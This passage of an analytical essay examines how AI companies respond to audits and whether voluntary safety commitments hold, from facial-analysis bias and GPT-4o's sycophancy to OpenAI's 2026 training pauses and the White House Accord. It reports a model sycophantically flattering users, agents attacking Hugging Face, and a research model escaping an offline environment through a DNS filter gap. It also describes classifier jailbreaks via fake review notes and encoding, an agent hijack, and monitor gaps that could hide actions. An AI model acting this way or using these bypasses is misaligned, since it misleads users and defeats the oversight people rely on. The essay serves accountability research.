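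The companies could easily have missed the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one standard set of test photographs, and 86.2% in another, had lighter skin. Because software could do badly on everyone else and still get a high score, the researchers collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted these by gender and by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale for the latter.

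In August 2018, Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) also reports tests of Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the share of faces each company's software got wrong. Where it gives two figures, the first is from the original study and the second is from August 2018.

| Company | Named in the first study | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
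|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% → 17.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first study released new versions within seven months, and their software improved. Amazon and Kairos, which the study did not cover, give reason to doubt that this kind of software was simply improving everywhere. In August 2018, their software misread darker-skinned women about as often as the named companies' software had before the study came out.

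The comparison has several weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs before, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. There were only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. The researchers also sent the named companies their results before publication, so those companies learned exactly what was wrong. A private letter might have had some of the same effect, and we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the information and how much from the embarrassment. The named companies also knew what kind of photograph the researchers used, so some of the improvement may not carry over from official portraits to, for example, pictures taken on a dark street.

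Even so, a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% in a few months is hard to explain without the study. The repair was also fairly simple. Microsoft said it had added more varied photographs to its training data, which is routine for a team that trains such software. It was harder to decide whether software should guess people's gender from their faces at all, and no error rate could settle that question. Microsoft didn't announce that it would withdraw the feature until 2022.

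### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image previews seemed more likely to show white faces. The best-known example was a tall image with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. The preview showed McConnell even when users swapped the two men's positions.

*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a later outside study prompted by these complaints, explains how such software works. It scores each part of an image by how noteworthy it is likely to be, then crops the image to keep the high-scoring parts. The users knew none of this, but they could run a very easy black-box test by posting two faces and seeing which one the software kept.

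Twitter had tested the software for bias before. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, the company described comparing faces from different demographic groups, 200 times for each pair of groups. It said its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias. But it conceded that it should have anticipated the potential for harm when designing the product, and it planned to rely less on automatic cropping.

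The company's machine learning ethics team then ran a larger test and published the results in May 2021. The software departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men, and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The gap between white women and Black women was 7%. Users were right that the software was biased, but the bias was much smaller than the viral examples suggested. Few outsiders could have measured it earlier, because Twitter did not release the software until it published these results.

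By then Twitter's phone apps had begun to show ordinary photographs uncropped, and people could preview a picture before they posted it. The ethics team concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photographs. Twitter could make this change because the cropping algorithm did a small job that users were happy to do themselves. The maker of the health chatbot can't fix its product this way, because it can't leave medical advice to the patients.

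In August 2021, Twitter offered outsiders prizes of $500 to $3,500 for finding other harms in the cropping software. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them until the software scored them higher. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that the software gave text in Latin script higher scores than text in Arabic. The ethics team had measured race and gender, but not body shape or language, so the entrants found faults the team had missed. The contest came too late to have much effect on the apps, which had already stopped cropping most photographs.

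Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher who studies bias in design, said that Twitter's decision to open the algorithm was a step forward for social media research. But Costanza-Chock also said that companies need internal "bias and harms teams", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021). The outside work at Twitter had depended on such a team. Users raised the problem, but employees measured it, argued for the fix and organised the contest. Twitter laid off most of those employees fifteen months after the contest.

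### An update that OpenAI's testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own staff had noticed something wrong with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

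OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran the update on standard sets of questions, put it through safety tests, and had expert staff talk to it at length. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's. The update did well on the standard questions, and the users seemed to like it. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they talked about its tone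 and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against good numbers. It gave the numbers more weight, and later called this "the wrong call".

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the ratings used in training and the A/B test both depended largely on whether users liked the answers. A sycophantic model is good at getting people to like its answers, so the A/B test was likely to repeat the error in the training ratings. The experts' impressions were the only check that could easily have caught the fault, but OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give them. OpenAI also used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, while tests for direct harm by malicious users could block a launch.

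The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The experts had failed to convince OpenAI of the problem before launch. Users did so within three days, but only after they had been exposed to the fault. OpenAI could act quickly partly because it still had an earlier version without the fault.

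Outside evaluators would have had trouble helping because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. An outsider who retests ChatGPT after each new version wouldn't have known to test this one.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. This gives testers who have concerns more influence. OpenAI also added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, so testers may have measurements to support their concerns next time. OpenAI's managers still decide whether a concern is serious enough to stop a launch.

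### Government tests before release

In September 2025, Anthropic said that government testers had found faults in its classifiers before release. The classifiers are filters that read a conversation and block dangerous content, such as help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic had given prototypes to UK AISI and US CAISI, whose testers tried to get past them.

In one attack, the testers added notes falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, and the filter let it through. Anthropic patched this. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, one technique that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filter didn't recognise it. Anthropic could have blocked that particular encoding, but it decided that the attack exposed a weakness in the design and rebuilt part of the system.

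Anthropic didn't need public pressure to make the change. It had asked for the tests and wanted the filter to work, and a successful attack made the problem hard to dispute. The testers also worked on early versions, when the design was still relatively easy to change. But this account is Anthropic's own, and a company has reasons to describe its work with governments as productive.

OpenAI reported a similar case that month, but in a product already in use. US CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

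That is much faster than the seven months the facial-analysis companies took, and the type of fault probably explains much of the difference. An engineer can usually fix a security flaw without retraining a model. Software companies also have staff on call for security flaws, but few companies have anyone on call for problems such as a chatbot giving worse advice in one dialect.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

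OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026 because of what it had found. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The reasons it gave were its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

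The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The company had already imposed a broader halt immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when it stopped its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

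OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from its new security standards, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also requires staff to pause a training run or test immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give dates for the two-week pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the first halt in July. The public learned of the pause from the company and had no independent way to check what had stopped.

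A month later, an incident involving an internal research model tested the new alarm rule. On 20 September, the model was working on a research question in an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

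OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for all of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed without internet access on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. OpenAI planned a new run with better alignment training instead of restarting the one involved in the escape.

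The September pause is better evidence than OpenAI's response in July that a company can stop itself. In July, agents had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before. The September escape, in which a model asked a chatbot for help, had no known victim, and OpenAI's own monitor detected it. The company still gave up several days of work on its most valuable models.

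But OpenAI was under considerable pressure at the time. Condon notes that it announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and that lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have done the same without that pressure. Another developer looking at similar risks could also reach the opposite conclusion. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

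The pauses led to lasting changes in how OpenAI works. On 28 September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation. OpenAI also replaced the shutdown method that had failed. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

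In an earlier pilot review, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the repairs. They could do so on a second visit if OpenAI invites them back.

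### Which conditions recur

The cases differ in who noticed the problem and in whether the public knew about it before the company acted.

| Case | Who noticed first | Public before the company acted? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis, 2018 | Outside researchers | Partly; the companies saw the results first | Released new versions within seven months |
| Twitter's cropping, 2020–21 | Users | Yes | Let people crop their own photographs, about eight months later |
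| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some internal testers | No, and OpenAI launched | Restored the old version after users had the new one for days |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Government testers | No | Patched the filters and redesigned part of the system |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | No | Stopped its most advanced training until 1 October |

In every case, someone inside the company had the authority and the skill to make the change. Buolamwini and Gebru could publish an error rate for Microsoft's software, but only the company's engineers were able to retrain it. A company that dismisses its in-house reviewers therefore also loses some of the benefit of outside research. At Twitter, the same few people measured the problem users had complained about and then used the result to justify changing the product.

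It also helped when the defect could be measured. GPT-4o is the closest case to a test of this, because OpenAI's experts gave it a correct warning, which it ignored when the warning conflicted with its measurements. The experts would have had a much stronger case if one of OpenAI's standard tests had shown that the new version agreed with false statements twice as often as the old one. Measurement also protects a company from overreacting, as in the case of Twitter's 4% figure.

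Publicity seems to matter most when the fault harms people other than the company. Microsoft and IBM could sell software that misclassified darker-skinned women until a study named them. Anthropic repaired its filter without that pressure because it wanted the filter to work. Confidential testing may therefore be enough to get security flaws fixed, but it may be much less effective for unfairness, where the company loses little by waiting.

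Most of the repairs were cheap compared with the product's value. A company could add photographs, drop a minor feature or go back to the previous week's model. OpenAI's pauses are the exception, and the first of them followed an attack that made news around the world. None of these cases shows a company permanently giving up a profitable product because an inside or outside reviewer found a problem.

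Something changed in all of these cases, so they can't show how often a finding with the same advantages changes nothing. A product manager told one ethics researcher interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues that a launch would go ahead regardless of the findings. Findings in that situation rarely become public, and there may be many of them for each one that leads to a change, as Gender Shades did.

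By these standards, the health chatbot's dialect gap has a reasonable chance of being fixed. The nurse's test produced a number that a journalist would understand at once. The engineers could try to fix the gap without retraining the model, by rewriting each question before the search. But they need to hear about it from someone who can get the work onto their schedule, and that was the fairness lead's job.

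Harms that build up slowly are much less likely to be fixed. If daily chatbot users gradually gave up their own dialect, returning to an older version of the model would not restore it, and the company would have to change how its models write for everyone.

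## Whether voluntary commitments hold under competition

AI companies have mostly fixed faults when the repair took little time or money. A thorough review before every launch takes longer, and a competitor can use that time to launch first. Since 2023, the largest developers have promised governments several times that they will do such reviews anyway. No authority can enforce these voluntary commitments as such, so a company can drop them when keeping them becomes a disadvantage.

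### Two companies and one launch

Suppose two companies are about to launch rival health chatbots. Each can launch now or first spend a month on a full review, which would probably find the dialect gap. The table shows what one company gains from each choice, in units that cover profit, reputation and anything else its managers care about.

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | 6 | 2 |
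| Company skips | 8 | 3 |

If the rival reviews, a company that skips earns 8 instead of 6, because it has the market to itself for a month. If the rival skips, a company that also skips earns 3, while one that reviews arrives late and earns 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Skipping earns each company more whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 3, when they could have earned 6 each by reviewing.

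A promise to review doesn't help if it doesn't change the figures in the table. Each company would like the other to believe its promise, but would then gain most by breaking it. This can happen even if nobody at either company is reckless. The table also includes patients' injuries only to the extent that they hurt the companies.

Real companies launch products repeatedly, which gives them a way to punish each other. Suppose each company reviews its launches until it catches the other skipping a review, then stops for good. A company that skips gains 2 on this launch and loses 3 on every later one. Let d be the chance, after each launch, that there will be another that matters as much. The expected number of later launches is d/(1 − d), so the threat deters skipping if 3d/(1 − d) is at least 2, or d is at least 0.4.

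That condition is not demanding, but it assumes the rival notices at once. If the rival needs two launches to find out, the cheat gains 2 on each before the losses begin, and d must be at least 0.63. By detecting cheating sooner, outside evaluators could help competitors keep promises to each other, as well as inform the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls placing evaluators inside each company the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

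The threat also fails if managers think one launch will decide the competition. A company that expects its next model to build all the later ones has little reason to fear what a rival will do two launches from now.

Customers can change the figures too. Suppose hospitals prefer a chatbot that has had a full review, so a company that skips the review while its rival does one earns 5 instead of 8. If both skip, hospitals have no reviewed chatbot to choose, and the figure stays at 3. Each company now does best by copying its rival, so both reviewing and both skipping are stable outcomes. With these numbers, a company should review if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, so the outcome can depend on whether the companies trust each other. But customers have to be able to tell which company did the review, and a patient choosing between two apps usually can't.

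### A race to the first powerful system

The best-known model of this problem for advanced AI is more pessimistic. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

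A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just under s − g, for a payoff of roughly s − g. Staying behind gives the follower s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore keep its place as long as s is no more than g/e. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

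A team can be careful without much risk of being overtaken if it is well ahead or if its rivals don't much mind losing to it. Extra teams tend to make this harder, because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind.

The most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If two fully hostile teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, half of the races end in disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. When both teams know both capabilities, two-thirds do. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and the races with a comfortable leader don't make up for this. However, the result covers information about how capable rivals are, not whether they are keeping a promise. An evaluator could reduce the danger by publishing whether companies keep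 their promises without revealing how capable they are, which is a reason to take seriously Anthropic's wish to redact details that might help its competitors.

These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, developers compete in one race for one prize, all safety work slows them down, and no customer, court or government can interfere. Real AI companies sell many products over many years, and a dangerous failure can seriously hurt its developer without ending the world. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

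Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield give a more hopeful account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Askell and Brundage both worked at OpenAI at the time. They agree that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but they treat the payoffs as something that people can change. Their five conditions for cooperation fit the chatbot companies well:

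- Each company has more confidence that the other will review.
- Reviewing together is worth more than 6.
- A company that reviews alone gets more than 2.
- A company that skips alone gets less than 8.
- Both expect to get less than 3 if both skip.

Companies could improve some of these figures themselves. For instance, joint safety research makes cooperation more valuable, and letting outsiders examine their work gives rivals a reason to trust them. Askell and her co-authors also want stronger incentives for meeting high standards, which may have to come from governments. They show that cooperation is possible under conditions that a company can recognise, but not that those conditions exist. To find that out, we have to look at whether companies kept their promises.

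### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined them a year later. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside their companies attack their models before release, protect model weights from theft, report on the models' capabilities and limits, and "empower" their trust and safety teams.

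In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They checked these against what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored 13%. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

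The 53% reflects what the companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. A company got a zero on an indicator if it had published nothing about it, even if it was doing the work, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Some companies may also have kept quiet about how they guard their weights because the details could help thieves. Others barely develop models and had few weights to guard. A yes on an indicator doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the promise. A company could get full marks for things it had always done.

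The yes-or-no scoring is especially weak at measuring in-house review, because a document describing a company's safety teams can earn a point whether those teams have thirty members or sixteen. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams during 2024 and still ranked first at the end of that year.

The 2023 promises gave the public something to check, and the most prominent developers generally had more evidence of keeping them than the rest. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60%, and every other company scored lower than all six. But nobody had arranged for the companies to report on their progress, so two years later four university researchers had to search hundreds of documents to produce even this rough assessment.

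At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the next set of promises, which were more specific about danger. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, policies that state what dangers a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

The nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies had published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

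This was a hard test for a young industry, and it measured only what the companies had written down. Still, Stelling's team also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. A developer could therefore have scored three times the median by making only promises that some competitor had already made.

Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", so they could decide against those steps without breaking a commitment. The frameworks also seldom made clear who had the final decision or could veto a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions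 without a clear justification.

Most of these frameworks wouldn't help with the health chatbot either. They focus on a few dangers chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking, and most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't thought of.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several of the companies that SaferAI graded measure risk partly by comparison with what competitors have released. OpenAI made the comparison explicit in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

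There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on ChatGPT may inconvenience its users without making the public much safer. The clause also resembles the strategy that supports cooperation between the chatbot companies, in which each company keeps reviewing as long as the other does.

But cooperation works there because the threat deters the rival from skipping. OpenAI's threat to loosen its own safeguards would hardly deter a developer that cuts corners, and that developer might even welcome it. The clause can also lower standards in steps. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak protections and OpenAI moves halfway towards them. A third developer with a similar clause can then cite both to justify loosening its own. All three would be less careful than before, even though each company that reacted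 kept stronger protections than the one it was reacting to. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, which committed the company to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take together.

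Anthropic gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, so its tests didn't produce the clear warnings it had hoped would persuade others. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and some of the protections it had planned for the most capable models were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Most importantly, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

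A developer that pauses alone is like the company in the chatbot example that reviews alone and earns 2. Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But competitors were also racing ahead when it made the promise in September 2023, and every careful developer could use the same argument to justify not pausing. Anthropic said it would still consider a delay if it believed it led the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Racing to the Precipice* also predicts that a team will take more precautions when it has a lead.

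To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why. SaferAI had found both the openness and the explanation lacking in other revisions. The new version also committed Anthropic to reporting regularly on its models' risks, and METR has used those reports to disagree with the company in public. Anthropic therefore replaced a promise about its actions with promises to disclose information, which are easier to keep and much easier to check but don't oblige the company to stop.

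### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Companies that believed this would expect a worse outcome if they all skipped safety work, which is one of Askell's conditions for cooperation.

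His plan had three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to at once. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic therefore committed to letting evaluators observe it, but any slowdown would depend on others.

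Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that replies arrived within hours on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

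None of these sentences contains a date, a speed or a number. Altman went furthest by also promising embedded evaluators, but OpenAI later gave them narrower access than he had described. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Two weeks later, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which makes that decision seem like less of a sacrifice.

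The companies might have had trouble agreeing on more. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, because such agreements can harm customers. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He is right about safety work inside one company, but an agreement among four companies not to train models above a certain size might need an exemption.

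Amodei conceded that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, since otherwise those projects would pull ahead. This matches the race model, in which the leader can give up its lead for safety but no more. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would show the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the leading companies.

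Others besides Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, were suspicious of Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A limit that froze everyone's position would suit the company in first place. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, but it gives companies further behind a reason to refuse his terms even if they share his fears.

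### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the companies put their names to something more definite. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", carries the signatures of President Trump and six executives. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

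The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | What the wording leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking | Which abilities are too dangerous |
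| Internal review | To "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and problems get fixed | The team's size, its budget and whether it can delay a launch |
| Outside review | To "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls | Who the evaluator is, what it may see and what it may publish |
| Board | An independent committee of directors to receive reports from all of these teams and ensure that problems get fixed | What happens if the committee is ignored |

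Companies that sign the accord promise to have both an internal team and an outside evaluator, so replacing either with the other would break the promise. The accord also calls for the internal team to have power, but doesn't specify which powers. Most of the companies that have closed teams since 2020 could have claimed at the time to be meeting the clause on internal teams, because other employees continued some of the work.

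Wang and colleagues had recommended improving on the 2023 commitments by making them precise, suited to each company, and publicly verifiable. The accord improves on the older text in one respect, because outside evaluators will check the controls and a board committee will receive the results, though the public won't necessarily see them. The clauses are no more precise than those of 2023, and they aren't suited to each company, since Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, has made the same promise as OpenAI.

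Trump called the "super intelligence" safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Still, the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not a law required them to (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

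*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the signed pledge was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. The same day also showed the pressures working against the pledge. OpenAI unveiled a range of more independent AI products, and during the presentation the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

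Governments can weaken even voluntary requests to companies before issuing them. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order that would have asked developers to give the government early access to their models for up to 90 days. He signed it in June with the period cut to 30 days. Politico called this the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

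### Commitments that cost something

Companies have sometimes given up sales for safety when no law required it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. Two months later, it offered the public a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model.

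Two months is a long time to hold back the most capable product in this market, and competitors could have used it to catch up. In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic chose to review without knowing whether its rivals would, so its decision counts against the view that competition always overrides voluntary commitments. OpenAI's pauses in August and September also delayed work on its most valuable models, although the company was under public pressure by then.

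However, the delay was less of a competitive risk for Anthropic than it would have been for most companies. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If its competitors were close to the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be in front. A developer whose nearest rival is three weeks behind would face a harder choice, and its decision would be better evidence of whether voluntary commitments hold. The danger was also easy to recognise, since a model that can break into computers could be used against Anthropic's own customers.

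Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies bring others along. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and says that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. In the chatbot example, a company that was the only one to skip its review would lose good engineers to its rival, so it would no longer earn 8.

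This is plausible in an industry that competes so hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, and he names no practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies that hear about it. His more basic objection is that Anthropic pulls its competitors into a faster race for capability as well as a better one for safety, since Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate.

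The practices that spread through recruitment will also tend to be the ones researchers care about. Many researchers care about alignment, but fewer choose an employer because of how its chatbot treats speakers of African American English.

Amodei, the executive who has argued hardest for leading by example, now also wants the law to require the practices that the example was supposed to encourage. His November essay proposes legislation with five parts, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and lists steps towards it that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

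### What happened in the chemical industry

The AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect properly, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public and the government would blame the whole industry. Later that decade, their trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow common principles and codes of practice on safety and pollution. The association had no explicit penalties for members who failed to keep those promises.

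Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, allowing for the size of their plants and the kind of chemicals they made. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

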